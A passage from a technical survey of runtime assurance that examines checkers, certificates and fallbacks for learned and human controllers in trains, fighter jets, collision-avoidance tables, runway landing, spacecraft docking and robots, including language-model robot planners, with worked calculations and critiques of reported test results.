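The detector could therefore protect a person on the track only at speeds up to about 34 km/h, and the limit would be lower on slippery rails. If braking fell to 0.5 m/s², stopping from 34 km/h would take 99 metres. The report gives the top speed of the runs as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in another, but at either speed the runs relied on the safety driver to protect people on the track.

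Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles once the system had settled down. However, the tests with deliberately placed obstacles used a mannequin in a reflective vest, in daylight and dry weather, at 20 km/h. They mention at least ten such runs, and ten runs without a miss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that misses one obstacle in four. Nothing checked the network's output, so the network was part of the trusted base.

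The AutomatedTrain project was more cautious. Its trains were to move without passengers at no more than 40 km/h, and it excluded level crossings. It planned no AI-based safety functions, citing current standards. The system compares sensor data with a digital map and reacts the same way to every object on the track, without trying to identify it. After an automatic stop, control centre staff decide what happens next.

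The project had two demonstration trains. One was a Stuttgart commuter train, on which the obstacle detection ran only in the background while a driver drove, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026). The other, Siemens' train, drove itself from a depot to its first station and detected obstacles on the way, according to the company's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*. Claij (2026) reported the announcement on 9 September in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*. Siemens concludes that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible, but the announcement includes no detection ranges or error rates.

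Czech engineers have also put sensors beside the track. Kampík's *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* describes a level-crossing sensor that detects an obstacle in under 0.6 seconds, after which ETCS limits approaching trains to 10 km/h. Such a sensor can warn a train before the crossing comes into view.

### A certificate for a free track

The controllers in these projects do not have to supply a certificate. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025), a presentation for the International Union of Railways, describes a separate project that does require one and cites the car design as its model. A neural network marks the path of the free track in an image from one camera. The checker looks for rails along both sides of that path in an image from a second camera. It then tests whether the rails are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes, and calculates how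 far the free track extends. Checking is simpler than finding the track because the checker only has to search along the marked path.

The network was trained on 650 images from a train simulation game and was about 90% accurate. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes work to develop the checker with the B method, a formal technique that railways have long used for safety software. The work is still a proof of concept, and the paper does not cover the full certification process.

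A more basic weakness in the safety argument is that an obstacle can be on the track without covering either rail. Henon claims that only a free track can look like two parallel lines at that spacing. But if a camera is 3 metres above the centre of a straight, level track, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide standing midway between the rails hides no part of either rail at any distance, so the geometric test would pass. The presentation does not explain how the checker would catch this. The certificate would also need something like the LiDAR density check for the space between and beside the rails.

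### Applying the five conditions

The answer differs for lines with transmitted movement authorities, for yards where a camera reads the signs, and for obstacles.

| Condition | Movement authority | Signs in a yard | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable hazard | Yes | Yes for the sign's shape, but not yet for the track it applies to | Yes, as "nothing solid within the stopping distance" |
| Check cheaper than search | Yes | Yes | Probably, with LiDAR |
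| Trustworthy evidence | Yes, from the track | Only with a trusted map of the signals | At low speed only |
| Safe refusal | Usually | Yes, if the train needs evidence to proceed | Yes, if there is still room to stop |
| Tolerable error rates | Yes, for existing equipment | Not shown | Not shown |

The checker-and-certificate design adds little where trains receive movement authorities, because a trusted checker is already in place and a learned driver could work under it. The checker's refusals are usually safe, and the main exceptions are in places like a smoke-filled tunnel.

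Shunting yards are the best candidate for a new certificate because speeds are low, the signs are standardised, and one owner can map all the signs. The KI-LOK checker still needs a test for which track a sign applies to, and trials on real images that count false "track free" readings separately. Refusing 10% to 20% of correct readings may be acceptable, because the camera gets many images of each sign as the train approaches. But each new image is also another chance to accept a wrong reading, so the designer has to measure errors per approach, not per image.

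The main limit on an obstacle certificate is range. The LiDAR unit on the Dutch train took readings 0.13 degrees apart. At 50 metres, that leaves gaps of about 11 cm, too narrow to miss a person. At 247 metres, the stopping distance from 80 km/h, the gaps would be 56 cm, wide enough for a person to stand in. In practice, the unit returned too few points beyond 90 metres to locate objects. With the trial's braking figures, a 90-metre range limits the train to about 47 km/h. An obstacle certificate therefore looks plausible for yards and depots, but not for main lines unless trackside sensors extend the train's view.

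It is also unclear how good obstacle detection has to be. EU rules allow a simpler approval if a system's functions are similar to those of the driver it replaces. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) points out that few published measurements show how well drivers detect obstacles. Until regulators have this baseline, a designer can measure the checker's error rates but cannot easily show that they are low enough.

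## Aircraft and spacecraft

An aircraft at cruising height can detect many hazards more easily than the trains in the railway projects, where detecting hazards far enough ahead was difficult. Many of the aircraft's hazards, such as the ground, prohibited airspace and excessive wing loads, are mapped or can be measured on board. Satellite and inertial sensors give its position and speed without image recognition. Engineers also have detailed models of how aircraft respond to their controls, and the industry is used to producing evidence for safety-critical software.

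Aircraft satellite receivers have their own checker, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs signals from four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth satellite provides a spare measurement. RAIM uses spare measurements to test whether all the signals fit a single position, and alerts the crew if they do not. The NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) treats RAIM as a form of runtime assurance. RAIM detects a faulty satellite but not an attacker who sends a consistent set of false signals.

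Refusing a controller's command is difficult in aviation because the fallback has to keep flying the aircraft and eventually land it. Garmin Autoland can land a light aircraft without a pilot's help in an emergency. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which succeeded. One success is little evidence of reliability, and Autoland does not check a pilot's individual commands, but the case shows that a fallback can bring an aeroplane to a safe state.

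### Pulling up before the ground

Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system on F-16 fighters, is the best evidence that a checker with a fallback can save lives in service. Fighter pilots can black out or become disoriented during hard manoeuvres. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

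The system combines the jet's position and performance with stored terrain data to predict a collision. As Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains, the roll and pull-up then come at the last moment, with a pull of 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. A rough calculation shows how much height this takes. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses 100 metres every second. In a 5 g pull, about 4 g is left to bend its path upwards, so the jet follows a circle of radius

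R = v²/(4g) = 200²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m.

An aircraft diving at 30° and 200 metres per second, pulling up along an arc of radius R (about 1,020 metres), loses R(1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, before it is level. If it first needs two seconds to roll upright, it loses another 200 metres, so the fallback has to start about 340 metres above the ground. Starting one second earlier would add 100 metres of margin but would interrupt more safe low flying.

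Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither organisation dates its figure, and Lockheed Martin's account refers to work in 2019 and 2020 as still planned, so the present total may be higher. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The number of saves alone cannot confirm that rate, because it excludes any crashes the system failed to prevent.

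The U.S. military is still investing in the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing expansion and upgrades, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet.

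In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the controller but submits no certificate. Instead, the system calculates whether a pull-up would still clear the ground. A learned controller could fly under the same protection, but it must not have the pilot's ability to override it. The navigation system and terrain data remain in the trusted base, so Auto GCAS offers no protection against a mast missing from the data.

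### Guardrails on a fighter jet

Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with a fallback controller's, so the pilot keeps some control, whereas Auto GCAS takes over completely. In a March 2026 paper, Singletary and colleagues report tests of Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomy software. The jet flew 14 test scenarios over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. Guardrails enforced limits on load, altitude and position while a human pilot deliberately tried to break them.

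| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, demanding far more than 4 g | Guardrails capped the command, but the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor | The jet stayed between them |
| A boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The jet turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
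| Boundary, altitude floor and load together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | The boundary and floor held, with slight excesses in load |

The fallback was a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction was shorter. It takes the jet away from a boundary without changing its height. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the load is 1/cos φ and the turning radius is V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s, a 60-degree bank produces 2 g and a radius of 2.4 km. A 75-degree bank, which the jet reached in one test, produces 3.9 g and a radius of 1.1 km. A jet flying straight at a boundary must start turning at least one radius away, plus the distance it covers while rolling. The load limit therefore determines how close to the boundary the jet can safely fly.

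Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is generous given that the aircraft exceeded the load limit. Guardrails limited the load by capping the command. That would be enough in their model, where the load approaches the commanded value without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the actuators. Exceeding a 4 g test limit by a fraction of a g is unlikely to harm a fighter, but the same error at a structural limit could be serious.

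The model also treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. The jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the group proposes preventing this by limiting pitch and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

In all these flights, the checker supervised a human rather than a learned controller, although the VISTA can fly under AI control. The mathematical guarantee holds whoever proposes the commands, but only for the model of the jet. A network might change its commands many times a second, or hold the jet against a limit for much longer than the pilot did, which could expose actuator behaviour that the model leaves out. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that is turning this research into products, so an independent test would be useful.

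Before these flights, the group used Guardrails to stop a quadrotor drone flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual wall. That was an easier case for the fallback, because a quadrotor can hover.

### A neural network with a table behind it

Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground because they move. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, handles this with a precomputed table. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds and other variables, the table lists a score for each of five options: carry on, or turn left or right, gently or sharply. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained neural networks to imitate it, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

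The networks only approximate the table, so they may sometimes advise a turn that the table rules out. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposed keeping part of the table as a safety net.

1. Engineers divide the possible situations into small boxes.
2. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that every piece of advice the network could give there agrees with the table.
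3. If the proof succeeds, the aircraft uses the network in that box.
4. If it fails, the aircraft stores that part of the table and uses it instead.

During flight, the checker only has to find which box the aircraft is in. Suppose the full table takes 2,000 megabytes, the networks take 2, and the proof fails for 5% of the table. The aircraft then stores the networks and that 5%, which together take 102 megabytes, about a twentieth of the full table.

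A refusal does almost no harm in this design, because the fallback gives the same advice as the original system. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the table, and the checker still needs correct measurements of the other aircraft. Engineers also have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network, which they would not have to do with a checker that tests each action.

The approach requires a trusted answer for every situation before training begins. ACAS Xu has these answers in a lookup table, which its neural network replaces to save memory. Most designers use a learned controller because they have no such table, so the method offers them little.

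### Checking a runway in a camera image

Landing by camera depends on perception, as driving does, but a runway is easier to check than a street because its position and dimensions are known. If a neural network marks the runway's corners in an image, a small program can test whether the marks fit the known shape by measuring the residual, the mismatch that remains after finding the best fit. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements for the test. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Runway Detection System* (Valentin et al., 2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) in this way to reject faulty network outputs.

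A simplified version uses two corners and an altimeter. In this example, an object's size in pixels in the camera image is 2,000 times its true size divided by its distance. The runway is 45 metres wide and its near corners appear 60 pixels apart, so the near edge is 2,000 × 45/60 = 1,500 metres away. The altimeter shows that the aircraft is 75 metres above the runway, and the near edge appears 100 pixels below the horizon. This gives a second estimate of 2,000 × 75/100 = 1,500 metres, which agrees with the first.

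Suppose a shadow leads the network to place one corner 6 pixels too far out. The width becomes 66 pixels and the first estimate falls to 1,364 metres, 136 metres less than the second. Errors of one pixel in each image measurement and three metres in height could together cause a disagreement of about 100 metres. A limit of 110 metres would therefore allow for these ordinary errors and still reject the misplaced corner. It would also reject a taxiway 23 metres wide, which would look like a runway about 2,900 metres away.

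A parallel runway of the same width and height would pass, so the checker also needs a satellite position to confirm that the aircraft is approaching the right one. Invented marks could also pass, because a faulty network could calculate where the corners would appear from a false position, leaving no residual. The altimeter rules out some false positions, but not one that is only too far to the left. For the marks to count as an evidence certificate, the network would also have to submit the signed image, and the checker would have to confirm that the marks lie on visible edges, as the lane checker does for cars.

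If the checker refuses early enough, the aircraft can abandon the landing and climb away, which needs no view of the runway. Abandoning the landing is much harder after touchdown.

### The FAA's runway-alignment study

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, examines that later stage. Its hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A flight management computer combines the estimates and steers. The study assumes design assurance level A, the strictest level, because a failure could be catastrophic.

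Each network has an input filter, which blocks images that differ too much from the training data. Blocking images is riskier here than elsewhere, because the aircraft has no guidance if the filters block the images from all three cameras. Paul and colleagues classify this loss of guidance as catastrophic too. The aircraft would need another way to steer while it brakes, perhaps by using inertial sensors to hold its last confirmed course.

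A network can also give a wrong answer for an ordinary image that passes the filter. Paul and colleagues accept that requirements on the network cannot prevent this, so they also require the flight management computer to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s with a heading error of 3 degrees would drift about 3 metres sideways in that time.

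This test cannot detect a mistake that all three networks make, and the study's example network suggests that this might happen. Its images came from a flight simulator, with one aircraft, one runway and one camera position. The network's combined error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night, even though about a quarter of its training images were night scenes. Three copies of this network could all perform badly at night, and if they made similar errors, their outputs would still agree.

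The study's main result is a set of safety arguments for such networks, based on three properties: the specified behaviour is the desired one, the system follows the specification, and nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. The last is the hardest to show, because engineers often cannot trace parts of a neural network to individual requirements. Paul and colleagues conclude that the approach is promising but needs more work to be robust and practical. Their report does not represent FAA policy, and the arguments still need evidence from a real system.

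### Spacecraft close to other spacecraft

A spacecraft approaching another usually has few obstacles, plenty of time and motion that follows simple equations. Suppose the target is in a circular orbit and moves through n radians of it each second. A second spacecraft at height x above the target is on one of the parking orbits described earlier if its forward speed relative to the target is

−2nx.

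For a 90-minute orbit, n is about 0.00116 radians per second. A spacecraft 100 metres directly above the target, neither climbing nor descending, therefore has to drift backwards at 23 cm/s to circle the target on an ellipse 200 metres high and 400 metres long. A checker can test the speed condition with one multiplication and one comparison.

If the forward speed is wrong by just 1 cm/s, the whole ellipse drifts along the orbit at 3 cm/s, or about 160 metres per orbit. The path could then run through the target after little more than one orbit. Correcting such errors takes some fuel.

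In the docking simulations by Dunlap and colleagues, described earlier, runtime assurance kept an aggressive controller within its limits. The group moved to hardware in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024). Neural networks that had learned an inspection task by trial and error flew drones that imitated a spacecraft's motion, while a runtime assurance system enforced limits on position and speed. This test is more relevant than the VISTA flights in one respect, because the system supervised a learned controller. However, the imitation did not include the lighting, delays or hardware faults of a real mission.

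The checker's evidence depends on the target. A space station can carry reflectors or transmit its position, which gives the checker simple measurements. For a dead satellite that tumbles and reflects sunlight unevenly, the checker may have to rely mainly on a camera and a neural network, which makes the network part of the trusted base. The checker can refuse an action more easily in that case than on a runway, because the spacecraft can retreat along a previously approved path.

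### What the standards and regulators allow

Aviation standards cover runtime assurance in general. Most of the systems above are of this general kind, in which the pilot or network sends a command and the checker does its own calculations. A controller that must supply evidence for its commands is a special case that only partly fits the main standard.

That standard is ASTM F3269-21, published in 2021 by the standards body ASTM International. It describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with simpler, trusted parts:

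- an input manager, which supplies assured data;
- a safety monitor, which detects danger;
- one or more recovery functions, whose output must be ready when needed;
- a switch, which always selects exactly one source of commands and has to avoid dangerous jolts when it changes over.

According to Brat and Pai, the monitor in the ASTM design receives only trusted inputs. A certificate from an unverified network is not a trusted input, even if it contains good evidence. The designer could have the input manager verify the signatures on the sensor readings before passing them on, but would still have to convince the regulator that the network's choice of readings cannot mislead the monitor. Brat and Pai's own scheme allows a monitor to receive both trusted and untrusted inputs.

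The ASTM standard supports using runtime assurance with functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process. In NASA's stricter guidance, Brat and Pai recommend keeping the normal assurance duties for the complex function, because a supervised system can still fail through unexpected interactions between its parts. They note that the standard itself warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

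This disagreement matters because the checker saves much less work if the network still needs its own assurance, although it does add protection. NASA's position is reasonable where the network can affect safety by some route other than its commands, such as a shared computer. The ASTM position is stronger where the checker is fully isolated.

Brat and Pai also want the monitor and fallback to keep working under the conditions that make the complex function fail. They accept that a more critical monitor may raise more false alarms. Their recommendations are preliminary and have no legal force. A separate NASA report lists the evidence needed for neural networks that engineers train in advance and do not change in flight. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published by the US Department of Transportation, includes runtime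 assurance among the ways to reduce risk but still calls for new AI-specific standards.

Europe's detailed rules for AI in aviation are not ready either. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA has not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA extended its concept paper, which is not a rule, to cover advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

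The main technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. Designers of learned flight controllers cannot yet rely on a finished version of either the European rules or this standard.

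### Which flight tasks meet the conditions

| Condition | Ground, altitude and airspace limits | Camera-based landing | Spacecraft docking and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable hazard | Yes | Yes, because the runway's position and shape are known | Yes |
| Check cheaper than search | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Trustworthy evidence | Yes, with accurate maps and navigation | Only if other sensors confirm the camera's result | Yes, if the target helps |
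| Safe refusal | Yes, if the recovery starts early enough | Usually before touchdown, but not shown afterwards | Yes, while the spacecraft can correct its path |
| Tolerable error rates | Good service record with pilots, but none with learned controllers | Not shown | Not shown |

The best candidate is an unmanned aircraft that must stay above the terrain and inside a fixed area. Its checker can use a standing certificate or simulate a recovery turn, so the learned controller does not need to supply evidence. The fallback is even simpler if the aircraft can hover. For manned airliners, regulators' limit on catastrophic failures is much stricter than anything the VISTA flights could demonstrate.

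A certificate from the controller would add most in camera-based landing, because the checker otherwise has no simple way to tell whether the network has found the runway. The first uses should keep an independent navigation source and leave the aircraft enough height to climb away. Steering on the runway by camera alone does not yet meet the conditions, because either a wrong estimate or a refusal can cause an accident.

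## Robot arms, mobile robots and robots directed by language models

A robot arm bolted to the floor has an easier fallback than an aircraft, because it can brake and hold still. Its main safety requirement, that the arm be at rest before anyone can touch it, is also easy to specify. Both the fallback and the requirement are harder to define when a robot walks, handles soft things or follows a plan that a language model wrote.

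### Keeping an arm away from people

The usual condition for arms is speed-and-separation monitoring. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows or stops when that distance falls below a minimum. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives the minimum as

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The symbols are:

- v_h, the person's speed towards the arm, which designers take as 1.6 m/s if the system doesn't measure it;
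- v_r, the arm's speed towards the person;
- T_r, the time the system takes to react, and T_s, the time the arm then takes to stop;
- B, the arm's braking distance;
- C, how far a person can reach towards the arm before the sensor detects them;
- Z_d and Z_r, the errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

The rule resembles the RSS distance between two cars, except that it assumes the person never slows down. Suppose T_r is 0.1 seconds, the arm decelerates at 3.33 m/s², C is 0.85 metres and the two position errors add up to 0.12 metres. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the minimum distance depends on the arm's speed as follows.

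| Arm's speed | Person's walking | Arm's movement | Reach and errors | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.97 m | 1.46 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.97 m | 1.86 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.97 m | 2.89 m |

An arm can therefore slow down as someone approaches and stop only when they come close. In its 2025 revision of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO added the technical specification's rules for shared workspaces. A designer who uses this condition rather than a new one has to defend only the sensor and the stopping time.

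The checker here works without any input from the controller, so the controller can be a learned one. But the minimum distance is large, and most of it allows for the person's walking and reach. A finer check can use the arm's planned path. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, describes an experiment by Thumm and Althoff in which an arm learned a task beside a person. A safety layer allowed each action only if the arm could still come to a full stop before the person could enter its range, and otherwise stopped the arm. The layer also improved the learned controller, because collisions no longer cut training runs short.

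Suppose an action lasts 0.1 seconds, braking takes another 0.3 seconds, and a hand moves at up to 2 m/s. By the time the arm stops, the hand can be anywhere within 0.8 metres of its present position. The checker can accept the action if the arm's path stays outside this region until it stops. The person can work closer than before, since the checker no longer has to add 0.85 metres to allow for an untracked reach. But the hand-tracking equipment becomes part of the trusted base. Thumm and Althoff worked in simulation with recorded human motion, so their results don't show how often a real tracker would lose a hand behind a box.

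### A certificate that ends at rest

An arm stops within its own reach, whereas a mobile robot needs somewhere to stop. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, built a planner called GeoDiff that has to prove where the robot will come to rest. Each plan is a sequence of movements, and its certificate contains:

- a code that ties it to one task and one version of the map;
- a division of the whole motion into short pieces, with no gaps between them;
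- for each piece, evidence that every part of the robot's body stays clear of every obstacle;
- for each movement, the range of states it can start from and end in;
- a region that contains every position where the robot could come to rest.

The checker tests whether the robot's body stays clear of obstacles throughout the motion, whether the robot could also brake safely from every point where braking is allowed, and whether the resting region lies inside the goal. The evidence of clearance is often a direction along which one shape lies entirely beyond the other. Such a direction exists whenever two convex shapes don't overlap. Finding it can take a search, but the checker only has to project both shapes onto it and compare the results.

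Certificates can be less cautious if the checker accounts for errors that two measurements share. Suppose a robot is measured at position 0 and an obstacle at 1. An unknown shift of up to 0.3 affects both measurements equally, and their separate errors are at most 0.08 and 0.07. If the checker treats the shift as two unrelated errors, it calculates a minimum gap of 0.25. But a common shift can't change the gap, so the true minimum is 0.85. The designer has to know that the two errors have the same cause, because equal sizes don't prove it.

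GeoDiff's repair step can fix a plan that fails only at the end. Suppose the goal allows an error of 5 cm either way, and the robot could stop anywhere from 2 cm short of the centre to 7 cm beyond it. Shifting the last movement back by 2 to 3 cm brings the whole range inside the goal. If the range were 11 cm wide, no shift would work, and the planner would need a slower approach that narrowed it. In two dimensions, the planner finds the permitted shifts by solving a quadratic inequality for each corner of the region. The shift also changes where the robot's body passes, so the repaired plan goes through the full check again.

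Zheng and colleagues' main test used 139 tasks from floor plans scaled so that a typical door was 90 cm wide. A robot 90 cm long and 62 cm wide had to pass through a doorway, turn and stop within 5 cm of its goal. Each planner had 15 seconds.

| Planner | Certified tasks out of 139 |
|---|---|
| Stopping condition only | 44 |
| With repair | 50 |
| With reuse of repeated calculations | 55 |
| With both (GeoDiff) | 61 |
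| Best conventional planner, with its routes converted | 13 |

The conventional planner found a route in 119 of the tasks, so finding a way through was much easier than proving a safe stop. On maps from a public obstacle course, with a body shaped like a small wheeled robot, GeoDiff certified 202 of 270 tasks, compared with 3 for an earlier version of the planner. Repair doesn't always help, because it uses time the planner could spend on other routes. With only 5 seconds for the floor-plan tasks, GeoDiff certified 20, two fewer than the version without repair.

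The other 78 floor-plan tasks can't all be counted as false refusals, because nobody established how many had a safe solution. A robot can stay where it is when it has no certificate, but it would have done so in more than half of the floor-plan tasks.

Zheng and colleagues then had a simulated robot follow certified routes. Certificates existed for 18 of 28 floor-plan tasks, and the robot ran each of those 18 five times without disturbances and five times with them. It stopped correctly in all 90 undisturbed runs and in 88 of the 90 disturbed runs. It collided in the other two, both on the same task. The software had extracted only the route from each certificate and left out other instructions that the proof relied on, so the collisions don't contradict the proof. But a designer has to either send the certified movements themselves to the motors or prove that the driving software stays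 within their limits.

The map must also include every solid object for as long as the certificate is valid. A person who walks into the corridor invalidates the certificate, so a robot working among people still needs a separation rule like the one for arms.

### Robots that fall when they stop

A two-legged robot in mid-stride can't stop safely by cutting its motors, because its joints may go limp and let it fall. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, it falls to the floor in a little over 0.4 seconds, and at 70 kilograms it releases about 620 joules. A robot 1.7 metres tall can land with its head 1.7 metres from its feet, so it can hit someone who would be safe under the separation formula if the machine stopped upright.

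The fallback has to keep balancing. In a common simplified model, which treats the robot as a single mass moving at constant height h on weightless legs, a robot walking at speed v can stop if it places its foot a distance

x = v·√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass. With h = 0.9 m, x is 0.30 metres at 1 m/s. If the robot can place its foot at most 0.5 metres ahead, it can stop in one step only below about 1.65 m/s. A checker could use this as a standing certificate and refuse any command that would leave the stopping point out of reach.

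The check takes little compute, but it adds to the trusted base. After a refusal, the legs, battery, balance sensors and balancing software must all still work, and the floor must not be slippery. An emergency stop button that cuts the power suits an arm, but it would make a balancing robot fall. It is better for the robot to sit or crouch before the power is cut, though this takes time and needs clear floor. Four-legged robots have an advantage because they can stand with their feet wide apart and lower themselves.

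In 2025 ISO was working on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including legged ones, but had not published it by the end of the year. Until the standard is published, designers have to build the safety case from more general machinery standards, which offer little guidance on how a machine should fall.

### Contact, soft objects and surgery

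For some jobs the arm has to touch people or may do so by accident. The hazard then becomes a limit on force. If a hand behaves like a spring of stiffness k, and m is the combined effective mass of hand and arm, the force in a collision stays below F as long as the speed satisfies

v ≤ F/√(mk), where 1/m = 1/m_hand + 1/m_arm.

If the effective mass is 0.6 kg for the hand and 12 kg for the arm, their reduced mass m is 0.57 kg. With a stiffness k of 75,000 N/m and a force limit of 140 N, the arm may move at up to 0.68 m/s, which a checker can easily test. But the formula applies to a blunt arm hitting a free hand, not to a hand trapped against a table. It also fails if the gripper holds a knife, which can cut at a far smaller force, so the checker also needs data on what the gripper is holding.

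Soft objects are harder because too little force can be as bad as too much. To hold a 150-gram tomato between two fingers, each finger must press with at least 0.15 × 9.81/(2f) newtons, where f is the coefficient of friction. For a dry tomato with f = 0.5, that is about 1.5 newtons. If the skin bruises at 4 newtons, the checker can keep the force between those two limits. But if the tomato is wet and f falls to 0.15, each finger must press with 4.9 newtons, so no two-finger grip can hold the tomato without bruising it. The checker would have to refuse the grasp before the lift, because opening the gripper afterwards drops the tomato. To do that, it would need evidence about wetness and ripeness, which a force sensor doesn't provide.

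Surgery has both kinds of hazard. An instrument must stay out of certain places, such as the space around a nerve, and a program can compare the tip's position with a map of forbidden zones. Orthopaedic robots already work this way. Stryker's Mako, for example, keeps the surgeon's saw inside a boundary planned from a CT scan. Bone suits the method because it keeps its shape, and a tracker fixed to the bone moves with it. If the tracker can be wrong by 0.5 mm and the match between scan and patient by 1 mm, a zone with 2 mm of clearance leaves a margin of 0.5 mm. In the abdomen, organs shift when the patient breathes and change shape when the surgeon pulls on them, so the nerve may no longer be inside the planned zone.

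Tissue damage has no such boundary, because an instrument inside the permitted zone can still tear a vessel. Whether a pull tears it depends on the vessel's wall, its attachments and the patient's health. A cap on force would prevent the worst cases, but a frail vessel could still tear under a pull that a healthy one would withstand. Freezing the instrument isn't always safe either. If it grips tissue that moves with the patient's breathing, a rigid hold will pull on that tissue, so the fallback may have to follow the motion gently while the surgeon takes over.

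### What a list of actions leaves out

A language model directing a robot usually writes a list of steps, such as "go to the laboratory, inspect the sensor", rather than proposing motions. Other software turns each step into movement, so a checker that reads only the list can miss what the robot does while carrying it out.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never enter a construction area. Its plan contains only "go to the hall", so a checker finds no forbidden place in it, but the shortest route to the hall runs through the construction area. GARV therefore needs an *action contract*, which lists every route the navigation software might take for each command. It then follows all these routes on a map of connected regions, tracking the rule's state along the way. With 100 regions, a two-state rule and a three-action plan, it has at most 800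 combinations to examine.

GARV found the hazard in all 12 test cases that hid one in this way, and it gave the right answer on 16 controls. Das and colleagues also ran 14 cases with an existing language-model planner and an existing safety monitor. The monitor alone accepted two plans whose routes broke the rule. Five other cases produced no verdict because the two programs used different formats for the "inspect" command. A checker has to treat such an error as a refusal.

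One safe route isn't enough if the navigation software is free to choose another. In one case the usual route was safe, but an equally short one crossed the forbidden area. GARV can propose a safe route instead, though the guarantee then holds only if the robot is forced to take it. Across 90 tests with a hazard on the shortest route, it found a safe alternative within the permitted length in 72. Simply deleting the forbidden region from the map and searching again did just as well in all 90. GARV's method is more useful for rules that depend on history, such as "visit the checkpoint before entering". (The paper's discussion section calls the checks of several possible routes untested, although its own results section reports them.)

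The study used no physical robot. The certificate also depends on a complete map and contract, so a doorway missing from the map or a movement missing from the contract can make it worthless.

### Checking the steps that cannot be undone

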